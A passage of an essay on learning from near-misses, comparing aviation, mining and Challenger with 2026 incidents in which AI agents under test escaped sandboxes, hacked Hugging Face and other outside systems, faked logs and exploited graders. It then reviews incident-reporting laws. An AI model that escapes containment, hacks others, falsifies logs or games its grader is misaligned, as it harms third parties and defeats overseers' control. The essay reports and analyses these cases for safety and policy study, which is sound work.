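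Haunschild and Sullivan considered regression to the mean in one of their tests. They found that past errors of a given kind reduced later errors of that kind only in accidents with a single cause, and argued that regression to the mean would have affected the more complicated accidents too. This is a fair defense of that result, but it doesn't apply to all the others.

The airline near-miss result is less vulnerable to regression to the mean. An airline with an unlucky year for near-misses will probably have fewer near-misses the next year, but that bad luck gives no reason to expect fewer accidents. Regression to the mean also cannot easily explain why airlines improved after one kind of near-miss and not after another.

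Changes in reporting make these records harder to interpret. In 1984, the FAA introduced a computerized system that substantially increased the number of incidents reported. Haunschild and Sullivan therefore also analyzed accidents separately, because accidents are hard to conceal. They could not tell whether recorded pilot errors declined over the period because pilots made fewer errors or because investigators blamed pilots less often.

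People may also have a reason not to report. *Prevent or Report?* examines companies that depend on contractors both to prevent near-misses and to report them. The company usually cannot see a near-miss, so a contractor who reports one reveals a failure to prevent it.

Automatic monitoring solves that problem, but the numbers are still hard to interpret. Georgetown University describes a month of surveillance at four airports, which looked for aircraft on taxiways that came within three seconds of a possible collision. Atlanta had 21 such events and Memphis had five. But Atlanta had about 253,000 encounters between aircraft and Memphis only about 16,000, so the rate in Memphis was more than three times as high. None of the four airports had a taxiway collision that month, and a high rate could mean either that an airport is dangerous or that its pilots and controllers are skilled at working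 with small gaps.

Many airlines entered the industry, merged or failed between 1983 and 1997, so the disappearance of bad airlines could be mistaken for an improvement in the rest. Both airline studies compared each airline with itself in at least some of their analyses, which largely avoids this problem. In mining, closures and production cuts could exaggerate the apparent benefit of a disaster, because a mine that closes or produces less after a fatal accident is less likely to have another one, whether or not anyone learned from it.

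### Steady learning or crisis and decay

These studies bear on a dispute about whether organizations become safer by learning steadily as they correct many small failures, or change mainly after disasters and then drift back.

American Airlines' accident rate fell from 24.8 per million departures in the late 1950s to 3.8 in the early 1980s, and most other large U.S. airlines improved too. The decline is consistent with steady learning, but it doesn't by itself show what airlines learned from their own failures. Haunschild and Sullivan's results on incidents are stronger evidence because they compare airlines in the same period.

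They also found that, across the whole industry, airlines with more severe past events had higher event rates afterwards. This counts against the idea that airlines learn mainly from their worst events, though one reason for the pattern may be that severe accidents are a sign of a badly run airline. Among airlines that flew few types of aircraft, however, more severe events predicted fewer later ones, so the evidence is divided.

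The studies of rockets, mines and drug companies favor the view that large failures prompt learning, which then fades. The launch results are the least secure because of the doubts about the method. The mining result is more convincing in one respect. Regression to the mean would return a mine to its usual risk immediately after a bad year, but the risk fell well below that level and climbed back over five years. That pattern could come from a lesson that people gradually forgot or from a temporary cut in production.

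Madsen's conditions for learning from a near-miss help reconcile the two views. Airlines learned from small events when they knew that such events had caused accidents. So some of what looks like steady learning depends on earlier disasters, from which people learned which small events to take seriously. An airline that responds to a near-collision on a runway today may be acting on what the industry learned from a fatal collision decades ago.

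This would explain why aviation learned from some near-misses but ignored the steep landings at Burbank. It also suggests that steady learning is hardest in a new industry, where few accidents have happened and people do not yet know which small failures could lead to one.

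## How AI developers handled warning signs in 2026

AI developers are in much the same position. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. An *AI agent* is an AI model that carries out multi-step tasks using tools such as a browser or a terminal. Nobody at OpenAI had told the agents to do this, and more than a week passed before anyone there realized what had happened. Yet staff had seen agents reaching the internet without permission about six weeks before the break-in.

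The agents were taking a test called ExploitGym, which measures how well a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. OpenAI ran the test in a *sandbox*, a computing environment meant to be sealed off from the internet and from the company's other systems. The company had switched off some of the safeguards it uses in its products because it wanted to measure the models' full abilities. The agents could still reach one internal server from inside the sandbox, and they downloaded software packages from it.

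### What staff knew, and when

OpenAI's technical report on the incident includes enough dates to reconstruct the main decisions. It rarely specifies the standard that staff were applying, so the baselines in this table are partly inferred.

| Date in 2026 | What staff knew | Apparent baseline | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late May | Agents were leaving messages on the server and reaching the internet | The rule that these agents worked alone and offline | Agents went on using the server in both ways |
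| June 27 | Agents in a hacking test were scanning the internal network | Possibly, the behavior to expect in a hacking test | On-call staff let the test run |
| July 5 | Agents had taken administrator control of the server | The server's normal, secure state | Responders rebuilt it, and testing resumed on July 7 |
| July 17 | Someone had broken into Hugging Face | None, since nobody had connected the break-in with the tests | Staff asked whether OpenAI's data was affected |
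| July 19–20 | Agents were inside OpenAI's own systems and had held Hugging Face passwords | OpenAI's security rules | Responders stopped the test |

On May 12, an agent left the first message, a note asking other agents for a missing file. By May 26, agents had also used the server to reach the internet. Around that time, an internal team noticed both the messages and the internet use. This was clearly an anomaly under the original design, but some other tasks allowed limited browsing, which may have made an agent on the internet look less strange than it should have. The report does not explain what the team did with its discovery.

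On June 27, a security tool detected the scanning. Responders traced it to ExploitGym and worked out that the agents were using the server both as a message board and as a way into the wider network. The on-call staff advised that the test did not need to be stopped. OpenAI gives no reason for this advice. The staff may have taken the hacking as a sign that the test was working, since ExploitGym asks agents to hack. If so, they overlooked where the hacking was happening. The agents had taken control of the server the day before, and nobody found out for another eight days.

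Staff discovered the takeover only because the agents used the server so heavily that it stopped working late on July 4. Over the next two days, responders took it offline, removed a shared password, blocked the route the agents had used to gain control, and told the software's maker about the flaw. The leaders in charge of the response did not know about the message board or understand why it mattered, although the internal team had seen it in May and the on-call responders had identified it in June. The equivalent information at OpenAI seems never to have been included in a briefing, whereas NASA's O-ring temperature data was in a briefing but disappeared from it on the way to headquarters.

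The repair initially blocked the agents' attempts to regain administrator control through the rebuilt server. But within about a day of the restart they had found another way to the internet, and they soon had a new message board. Rebuilding the server had erased the old messages, but most of the agents ran on a model that had been trained while the first message board and the internet access were available, and the rebuild could not undo that training.

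OpenAI published two assessments of these decisions on the same day. The technical report concedes that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response." OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a summary for general readers, says they "should" have. The headline of Constantin (2026), *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, goes further than either document. Stopping the test on June 27 would have given staff a good chance of finding the compromised server. Whether it would have prevented the break-in depends on what they changed before restarting, since the July 5 investigation did find the compromise and testing resumed two days later.

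It is also unclear who had the authority to stop a run over a model's behavior. Responders had the authority to shut down a compromised server and did so. After the break-in, OpenAI planned clearer rules on who can pause a run and who can approve restarting it, which suggests that neither question was settled in June.

### Nine days to recognition

The break-in began on July 11. Over the next two days, agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face announced the attack on July 16 without knowing who was responsible. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* notes that Hugging Face had already contacted the FBI by the time OpenAI recognized the attackers as its own models.

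OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but as a customer worried about its own data. Its staff linked the agents to the Hugging Face incident only after a security alert on July 19, when the agents had begun attacking OpenAI's internal systems. Investigators found that the agents had saved files containing passwords that Hugging Face had also identified as stolen. If the agents had not attacked OpenAI, the company might have taken longer to learn what they had done elsewhere.

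About five and a half hours passed between the July 19 alert and the first steps to stop the test. During that time the agents read 956 passwords, keys, and other secrets, including some belonging to the tool that had raised the alert. Staff needed some of those hours to trace the alert to ExploitGym, although they had traced a similar alert to the same test three weeks earlier.

### What training had rewarded

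OpenAI trains its models partly by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and an automated grader rewards successful attempts. The rewarded behavior then becomes more common. Investigators reviewed the training of the model mainly responsible for the break-in and found that the grader had sometimes rewarded agents for getting around the limits of their environment.

One agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It got access to the original, copied it and received a high reward. Another had to give a social media post a particular timestamp, although the website offered no way to set one. The agent gave itself full control of the machine, changed the time and also received a reward. Investigators found that both this kind of probing and unauthorized data sharing by agents became more frequent over part of one training run.

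A grader that checks only whether a task is complete has a built-in outcome bias. It gives an agent that broke the rules the same score as one that solved the problem, much as the participants in Dillon and Tinsley's experiment rated the lucky project manager and the successful one similarly. Managers who do this may encourage a few shortcuts, but in reinforcement learning the effect is more direct because each reward changes the model. OpenAI is expanding its use of graders that also assess how an agent completed a task and reward it for stopping when a task is impossible.

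Unsolved tasks played a large part in the July break-in. None of OpenAI's models had ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and the test's creators say some may be impossible. These 198 tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board.

OpenAI says it had fixed the vast majority of the cheating it observed in training. That is probably true, but the company noticed the rise in these particular behaviors only when it searched past runs with the break-in in mind. It had the evidence in its records throughout May and June, just as the FAA had the radar tracks of close encounters near Reagan National.

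### Who investigated

OpenAI investigated itself, with help from outside advisers such as the security company CrowdStrike. It also invited METR and Redwood Research, two nonprofits that study the risks of advanced AI, to examine the agents' behavior. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI's account was 37 pages long and the outside account was 91.

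METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), for which three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices, found that roughly 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack on Hugging Face. It also complicated the explanation that the agents were looking for stolen answers. Many already had an answer that would have passed, but they wrongly believed that the grader would check how they had obtained it. According to METR, they attacked mainly to learn how the grader worked. A company that fixed only the leaked answers would have missed this motive.

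The review covered much less than an accident investigation would:

- OpenAI set the period as June 26 to July 13, and nearly all the transcripts the researchers read dated from July 7 or later.
- How the behavior arose in training, whether the safeguards were adequate, how OpenAI had investigated and what it planned to change were all outside the scope.
- OpenAI could remove any nonpublic information except a general description of the review's scope and terms.
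- The researchers could not run the main model, which OpenAI had locked away.
- The transcripts were so long that the researchers relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyze them, although agents running that model had taken part in the attack.

METR reported that OpenAI had removed nothing important to METR's conclusions beyond what the text notes, and that OpenAI's staff were forthcoming and provided more data when asked. METR also admitted that it didn't want to discourage other companies from inviting outsiders and that this had influenced its judgment about edits, though it stood by its conclusions. A reader commenting on the LessWrong forum's copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* objected that no other industry would call such a review independent.

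The objection is strongest on the questions that matter most for learning from near-misses. No outsider has published an examination of the late May sighting, the June 27 decision or the restart on July 7. OpenAI said in August that it was still reviewing how it responds to such events. The Rogers Commission could put Thiokol's managers under oath and ask why they changed their minds, but we know only what OpenAI's on-call staff decided, not why. *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (Sabin, 2026) reports that Alabama's attorney general has subpoenaed the company, which may yet produce an answer.

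### Two pauses

On July 21, one day after finding the evidence, OpenAI announced that its models had attacked Hugging Face. By July 25 it had stopped all work with the main model. On August 18, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed a broader measure. The company had stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and its largest planned training run was still on hold.

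This pause seems to have had causes besides the break-in. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) quotes the company as saying that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically." OpenAI had also decided that an unreleased model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability in its Preparedness Framework, the policy that sets its safety thresholds. OpenAI had committed in the framework to pausing development at that level. The pause may therefore show both that the company learned from an accident and that a rule written in advance can work.

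Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that OpenAI was rewriting the framework at the same time because most of it dated from 2023. Loosening a standard just as a product reaches its limit is how deviance becomes normal, though tightening it can be a sensible correction. The changes OpenAI described in August added requirements, but the test will be whether the next version still commits the company to stopping at a stated point.

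The most important new procedure requires staff to justify continuing work after a severe alert. OpenAI now uses automated monitors to examine agents' actions and their *chain of thought*, the text in which a model works through a problem before it acts. A severe alert summons staff at any hour, and OpenAI expects them to pause the work if they cannot show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. On the night before Challenger's launch, by contrast, Thiokol's engineers had to prove that the Shuttle was not ready. The June 27 test likewise continued because nobody had shown a need to stop it.

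This rule has drawbacks. OpenAI estimates that monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors. False alarms will also tempt staff to dismiss alerts quickly, which is the usual problem with a low reporting threshold. OpenAI says that its present monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the July break-in. But OpenAI had studied this incident to improve the monitors it used for its retrospective reviews, so detecting it again is an easy test, and the next dangerous behavior may look different.

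On September 20, an agent in an OpenAI training run found a gap in the network restrictions and reached a public chatbot service. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) quotes the company as admitting that it had assumed the model could not reach the live internet when it made its safety case, the written argument that the run was safe. OpenAI stopped the run, then paused all training and evaluation of its most capable models and any use of them with tools. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* adds that this was the company's second pause in three months.

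In late May, agents at OpenAI reached the internet from a training run, and the activity continued after staff noticed it. In September, OpenAI halted its most advanced work after one such event. This is strong evidence that the company had changed how it interpreted this kind of anomaly, but weaker evidence that it had fixed the cause, since an agent had again escaped from an environment the company believed was closed. The emergency stop also failed, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026).

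According to IANS, the pause was to last until OpenAI had confirmed that the gap was closed and had tested the system further. OpenAI's August report also describes tools, then in development, that would let staff quickly halt every test of a given type. Such tools would have made little difference on June 27, because the on-call staff saw no need to stop the test. OpenAI promised clearer rules on when to escalate a concern, which address that problem more directly but depend on staff recognizing the anomaly.

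### Anthropic looks back

Anthropic learned from its competitor's accident within days. After OpenAI's disclosure, it searched its own records for cases in which its Claude models had reached the internet from a test environment that should have been sealed, according to Tech.co's *AI Models Are Breaking Free*. It found three. On July 30 it announced that models under test had hacked into three outside companies without anyone noticing, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported.

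The lesson from OpenAI's accident reached Anthropic faster than warnings spread in aviation in 1974, when United's warning about the Dulles approach never reached TWA. But the episode also showed how little Anthropic had been able to see. OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026) dates Anthropic's incidents to between April and July. According to Fortune (2026), Anthropic disclosed in April that an early version of its Mythos model had escaped from a sandbox when told to try, and had emailed a researcher. The company therefore knew that its models could get out of at least one closed environment, but it apparently did not check its other tests for unplanned escapes until OpenAI's accident prompted it to.

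Anthropic first blamed the test environments, which had allowed access they should have blocked. In September it revised this explanation to include faults in the model's conduct. The revision matters because the company can simply correct the setting and keep using the model only if the setting was the sole fault. If the model also attacked real systems when it had reason to think they were real, it may do the same wherever the next wrong setting occurs. Anthropic reopened the question within about two months, whereas NASA's managers blamed the leak check for the nozzle failure of April 1985 and did not reopen the question when they should have.

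In August, Anthropic argued that its safeguards made a pause like OpenAI's unnecessary and pointed to a 186-page risk report, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. But by September 1, Anthropic had temporarily paused some of its own training, as Kahn (2026) noted in *OpenAI’s reports on its AI agents’ attack on Hugging Face*. The OECD summary attributes this pause, along with tighter security and organizational changes, to the three incidents.

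Anthropic's other disclosures concern 20 visa applications and a false tip to the police, which the company found about two months late. A developer that takes two months to find an anomaly could miss an entire sequence of events like the one at OpenAI, where the attack on Hugging Face came 46 days after the first unauthorized internet access in late May.

### Google, Meta and the UK's testers

Other organizations found similar behavior once they looked for it. Sabin reports that in the weeks after the attack, Meta also said its models had hacked real systems during testing. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates advanced models, documented 19 unauthorized actions by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in its own tests.

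There is less evidence about Google. It took part with Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI in a pilot assessment by METR in February and March, before any of these attacks. URIBurner's *Frontier Risk Report* (2026), a summary of METR's findings, counts 44 incidents in which models had acted against their developers' intentions, a combined total that does not show how many involved Google's models. METR had concluded by May that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small operations outside human control. All four companies therefore had a warning two months before the attack on Hugging Face, although it was general and so easier to dismiss than a compromised server.

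Developers reportedly have tens of thousands of further episodes under review. Like a count of aviation reports, that number does not measure danger by itself, and OpenAI alone went through millions of past runs. Most of the episodes may be minor, as most of the 15,214 encounters near Reagan National probably were. It would be more useful to know whether anyone sorts the episodes by how close they came to serious harm.

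Disclosure has also been uneven. In June, OpenAI's agents took over pages of a German wiki and used them as a message board. eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Confirms AI Agents Used German Wiki to Bypass Restrictions* reports that outside researchers found posts there about getting around sandbox restrictions. TechRadar's *OpenAI hid AI agent hijacking of German wiki forum for weeks* reports that OpenAI did not disclose the incident while it dealt with the Hugging Face attack, and that it is now writing a framework for when to disclose such events. The delay weakens the case that the company's openness in July had become its usual practice.

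### Normalization, bad engineering or misaligned models?

In December 2025, the security researcher Johann Rehberger warned that the AI industry was normalizing deviance in Vaughan's sense. He said companies were relying on output from AI models they knew were unreliable, and were giving agents more access with less supervision. They assumed these practices were safe because no attack had yet done great damage. He was mainly concerned with products that outsiders could trick, so he did not predict the events of July, but his description fits the on-call decision of June 27 fairly well.

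Just before the Hugging Face story broke, Zvi Mowshowitz made a similar complaint in *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems*: "We have become numb to all this." He meant that people now expected models to misbehave and reacted only when the behavior interfered with a product. Still, he credited OpenAI with pausing internal use of one model to build new safeguards and with describing the problem in detail.

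Many security specialists see the attacks as an ordinary operational failure. Axios' *Humans are leaving the door wide open for AI hacking* (2026) reports that experts attribute them to preventable weaknesses in test environments that people had built. In Michigan Public's *Why did OpenAI's and Anthropic's AI models hack other companies?* (2026), researchers say that companies that remove a model's safeguards for a test could do more to secure the sandbox. The computer scientist Cal Newport goes further in *Did OpenAI's New Model Go Rogue?*. He argues that breaking into servers is exactly what ExploitGym systems are for, and that "the real issue here was OpenAI's sloppiness."

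Researchers who work on *alignment*, the problem of making AI systems act as their developers intend, think this leaves out the most important part. Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident* calls the incident a textbook case of an AI pursuing success in ways its creators did not intend. Mowshowitz argues in *OpenAI Model Hacks Into HuggingFace During Cybersecurity Evaluation* that better infrastructure will not be enough as models become more capable, and that developers must fix the training but do not know how.

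The main disagreement is over whether the agents were doing what OpenAI had asked. *The OpenAI models that hacked Hugging Face*, a post on LessWrong, quotes Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, as saying the model "was doing what it was asked". The evidence published in August counts against this. In the reasoning that OpenAI released, one agent described the attack on Hugging Face as "arguably unauthorized" and carried on. METR found the same pattern among agents that joined the attack, while some others read the same messages and refused. If the attack had been part of the task, agents would have had no reason to identify it as out of bounds. The training records support the same conclusion, since they show the behavior becoming more common as the grader rewarded it.

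But the engineers are right that conditions made a great difference. In early experiments, OpenAI found that the instructions and software it uses in its products could make agents more than 100 times less likely to attack systems outside their task. If a hundredfold reduction had applied evenly in July, about seven agents would have joined the attack instead of 700. They would have had far less help from one another and might have failed. But they could still have done harm, since it took only one agent to find the first working Hugging Face passwords.

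The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan take a middle position. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) argued that societies can manage AI's risks much as they manage those of other powerful technologies, and that safety should not depend on perfectly aligned models. On this view, the agents' conduct is a real problem, but developers can also limit what a system may access, monitor it and build in ways to shut it down. This approach fits the July evidence well, because both the training and the containment had failed. It is less reassuring about the decisions of May and June, because monitoring had worked on June 27 and people had set the result aside.

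The three diagnoses are therefore less opposed than they look. An engineer can explain how the sandbox failed, and an alignment researcher can explain why the agents tried to leave it. Neither explains why the company kept running the test after seeing them leave, which is the question Vaughan's theory addresses.

### How far the Challenger comparison goes

The July 7 restart resembles NASA's handling of the O-rings. Staff found an anomaly, investigated it, repaired the part they understood and resumed work, which is close to the sequence Vaughan described. As with the nozzle joint, their explanation was correct but incomplete, and it let them avoid asking why the system kept behaving in ways its designers had ruled out.

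The earlier decisions fit the Challenger comparison less well. NASA had more than four years of erosion, reviews and signed waivers between the first damaged O-ring and the loss of Challenger, while OpenAI had about six weeks between the first unauthorized internet access and the attack. There is no sign that OpenAI's managers reviewed the agents' behavior and formally accepted it, and the leaders responsible did not know about the message board. Reagan National is a better comparison for May and June. In both cases, the warnings were spread among people who each saw part of the problem, and nobody was responsible for combining them.

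The short time could mean that deviance had not yet become normal, or that it becomes normal faster among AI developers, because they can run more tests in a day than NASA flew Shuttle missions in thirty years. Thousands of harmless runs can make an odd behavior seem routine within weeks.

Those harmless runs are also weaker evidence of safety than NASA's safe landings. The O-ring joint changed little from flight to flight, but each new AI model may be able to do things the last one could not. OpenAI describes an internal model that was told to post its results only on the company's messaging system. It spent an hour looking for a weakness in its sandbox, found one and posted the results publicly on GitHub. Earlier models in the same situation had given up, so anyone who had judged the sandbox by them would have thought it secure.

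The public response in 2026 was much faster than any NASA response on record before Challenger. OpenAI called the attack a "warning shot", as one would describe a vulnerable near-miss, and published a long account of its own mistakes within six weeks. But it was responding to an actual break-in that another company had already made public. The response therefore shows how OpenAI behaves after an accident, when most organizations pay attention.

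The September escape is a better test of learning from near-misses because it did no reported harm. OpenAI still stopped its most valuable work. This one good response is encouraging, but it came only two months after the attack on Hugging Face, and the studies of rocket launches and coal mines suggest that organizations remember a failure best soon after it happens.

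## Whether AI reporting rules capture small failures

When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, California already required AI developers to report dangerous incidents to the state. But on August 10 a state official told legislators that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. Earlier signs, such as the agents' messages to one another and their unauthorized internet access in May, were even further below the threshold. A legal duty to report near-misses could keep developers paying attention after the memory of an accident fades, but most government rules so far do not impose one.

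### California's threshold

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's SB 53 in September 2025. The law applies to companies that develop frontier models, the most powerful general-purpose AI models. According to *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026), a developer must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, or within 24 hours of discovery if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The reports go to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services.

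SB 53 recognizes four kinds of critical safety incident:

- Someone gains unauthorized access to a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, and this results in death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk, such as one of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, materializes and does harm.
- A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. This does not count if it happens in an evaluation designed to bring out such behavior.

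Only the deception category can include a near-miss, because the others require actual harm. This was partly deliberate, since amendments narrowed some categories to incidents that "actually result in harm," according to a California State Assembly analysis.

The July attack arguably qualified as deception. Mission Local notes METR's finding that the agents had faked parts of their activity logs, which looks like an attempt to mislead whoever was monitoring them. Officials could reply that the agents were taking a test, but that test, ExploitGym, measures how well a model can hack software, not whether it will deceive its developer. The requirement of materially greater catastrophic risk is harder to meet, and the developer is the first to judge whether an event meets it.

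A spokesperson for the Office of Emergency Services defended the threshold, saying the law "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable." Minor reports could easily overwhelm a small office.

SB 53's reporting threshold fits poorly with the law's purpose. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) explains that policymakers who regulate AI early may lock in rules that don't work, while those who wait may leave people exposed to serious risks. SB 53 is supposed to ease this dilemma by producing evidence about the risks. If the state learns of a loss of control only once someone is hurt, the evidence arrives too late to help policymakers decide when to regulate.

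Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the legislature's privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53. The state cannot easily tell, because a company that hides reportable incidents sends in nothing, just like a company that has none. The Army's near-miss system received no reports from around Reagan National for years, although Army helicopters were having close calls there.

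Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, believes his earlier bill, SB 1047, would have covered the attack. Newsom vetoed that bill in 2024. Wiener has an interest in saying so, but OpenAI's leaders, who opposed SB 1047, have since called for a stronger SB 53.

### Shorter deadlines in New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act and Illinois' SB 315 take effect at the beginning of 2027 and give developers 72 hours to report. This deadline is shorter than California's, but it applies only to incidents that meet the laws' definition. Fischer and Presta say that both laws use essentially California's definition, and that no AI breakout so far has clearly met it.

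Deadlines that run from discovery also don't limit how long an incident can go undetected. Hoefer (2026) reports in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* that one of Anthropic's models sent the Philadelphia police a false tip in July 2026, which the company detected in late September and told the police about in early October. Most of the delay came before the discovery, when a 72-hour limit would not yet have started. Such a deadline can also discourage developers from looking, since a company that searches its records every week will find more events it has to report than one that searches once a year.

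### The European Union

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report "serious incidents" to the AI Office without undue delay. As published in July 2025, a voluntary code of practice gives signatories two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm.

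OpenAI notified the AI Office about the Hugging Face attack, but the office judged the disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation. Fischer and Presta consider it unclear whether OpenAI had to report the attack. Under the EU AI Act, a serious incident involves death or injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, a violation of fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment, and the attack arguably involved none of these. The European Commission has said that cybersecurity breaches count, but its guidance is not binding.

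A near-miss is therefore outside the Act's definition. If OpenAI's on-call staff had stopped the test on June 27, before the agents reached Hugging Face, the company would probably have had no duty to report the event to EU regulators, even though others could have learned a lot from it.

### Control incidents and control near-misses

No US federal law clearly requires developers to report when their agents break out, so developers largely decide for themselves whether to do so. OpenAI waited a month to tell Australia's government that an agent had breached the country's Medicare statistics portal, and then wrote to a general public inbox. It later apologized. Google took nearly two months to reveal that its Gemini model had hacked three companies during an outside lab's test, and did so only when The Wall Street Journal asked for comment.

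The federal government began to respond on September 29, when OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a White House accord that commits them to controls and audits. In October, after Anthropic disclosed that a model had filed 20 visa applications on a live government website, the new White House Super Intelligence Force declared that developers must disclose incidents immediately. It assigned Emil Michael, a defense official, to design the disclosure process. "Super intelligence" is the administration's term for advanced AI.

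The most detailed part of the federal arrangements is *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response*, which NIST, the NSA and CISA published on October 16, 2026. NIST sets technical standards, the NSA is an intelligence agency, and CISA protects civilian networks. The document's ten practices are voluntary and mainly for organizations that train or test highly capable agents with little supervision.

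The guidance defines a *control incident* as an event in which an AI agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits its operator has set or the operator's ability to oversee it. "Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor an attacker directed the agent to act. For example, it is a control incident if an agent steals a file because this helps it finish a task, but an ordinary cybersecurity incident if an outsider tricks the agent into stealing it. A control incident counts even if it happens in testing and affects nobody outside the company.

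A *control near-miss* is an event that created a foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident but did not become one. For example, an agent might look for a way out of its sandbox and find none, or staff might discover an open route to the internet before any agent has used it.

These definitions cover much smaller failures than the state laws do. If an agent reaches the internet without permission and does no damage, it is ordinarily a near-miss, but under the federal guidance it can count as a control incident. OpenAI's discovery in late May, about six weeks before the attack, would probably have qualified.

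The wording still leaves room for normalization, because someone has to decide whether an action was "significant" and whether the agent was "uninstructed." On June 27, agents in a hacking test were scanning OpenAI's internal network, and on-call staff let the test continue. Staff who saw scanning as normal in such a test could have told themselves that the agents were following instructions. The guidance calls for organizations to set severity scores in advance, which should help, but it lists these scores as an area for future work.

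The definitions are nevertheless an advance. As recently as July 2025, there was no agreed definition of an AI incident, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), which chose to include near-misses.

### Evidence, causes and restarting

According to Hoefer, organizations following the guidance should preserve evidence, keep logs that an agent cannot easily alter, and reconstruct what the agent did. They should then analyze the root cause, write an after-action report, and strengthen their controls before resuming work.

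Several of these steps might have helped OpenAI in early July. Responders erased the agents' messages when they rebuilt the compromised server, and they did not ask why the agents kept trying to get out. Checking the whole environment before the restart might also have revealed the other route to the internet that agents were using within about a day.

Johnson (2026) reports in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* that the guidance also calls for executives to be more involved in decisions to pause and restart, once they know the risks. That condition is essential because the leaders in charge of OpenAI's response in July did not know about the message board. Giving them the decision would have achieved little unless someone had also told them what other staff had seen.

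This table compares the main rules:

| Rules | Who reports to whom | Deadline | Does a near-miss in internal testing count? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Frontier developers to the Office of Emergency Services | 15 days, or 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | Only some kinds of deception |
| New York and Illinois laws, from 2027 | Frontier developers to the state | 72 hours | Essentially as in California |
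| EU AI Act | Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to the AI Office | Without undue delay; 2 to 15 days under the code of practice | No |
| White House task force | Developers to federal officials | Immediately | Unclear |
| Federal guidance | Organizations that train or test advanced agents to NIST, the NSA and CISA | Voluntary | Yes |

Only the voluntary rules clearly include near-misses. The federal system for collecting reports is also unfinished. NIST held a workshop on AI incidents in May 2026, before the attack, and its November bulletin, *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), still lists information sharing as future work.

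### GovAI's seven recommendations

In September 2026, GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a brief from a think tank on AI governance, set out seven changes to the state and European rules:

1. Extend mandatory reporting to near-misses.
2. Include incidents that models cause during training, evaluation and internal use.
3. Require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near-misses.
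4. Require more reliable ways to trace an agent to whoever is responsible for it.
5. Specify which data developers must preserve.
6. Encourage early and candid reports by testing *safe harbor* arrangements, which protect those who report from some legal consequences.
7. Require developers to plan repairs, check that they make them, and share the lessons across the industry.

Extending reporting rules to cover testing is as important as extending them to cover near-misses. *A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (2025) compared AI with aviation and nuclear power and called for a mandatory system, but only for models already in use. That system would have missed the attack on Hugging Face, which came from a test.

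Being able to trace agents would have helped in July, when neither Hugging Face nor OpenAI knew at first whose agents were responsible. The agents had no identifier comparable to an aircraft's registration number that Hugging Face could recognize.

If GovAI's rules had been in force and OpenAI had treated the internet access of May 26 as a near-miss, the state would have heard about it by June 10, a month before the attack, under a 15-day deadline, or by May 29 under a 72-hour deadline. Whether that would have prevented anything depends on what officials did next. At Reagan National, years of reports and proposals did not get the helicopter route moved. GovAI's last recommendation, on following up repairs, is meant to address this problem.

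A broad duty would also produce many reports. Developers reportedly have tens of thousands of episodes under review, and a state office could not read a separate form for each. A severity score would let developers report the most dangerous near-misses individually and the rest as totals, much as nuclear regulators separate precursors from the thousands of reports they receive. Developers would still have an incentive to score their own failures low, so an outsider would need to check a sample of the scores.

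### How far aviation's model applies

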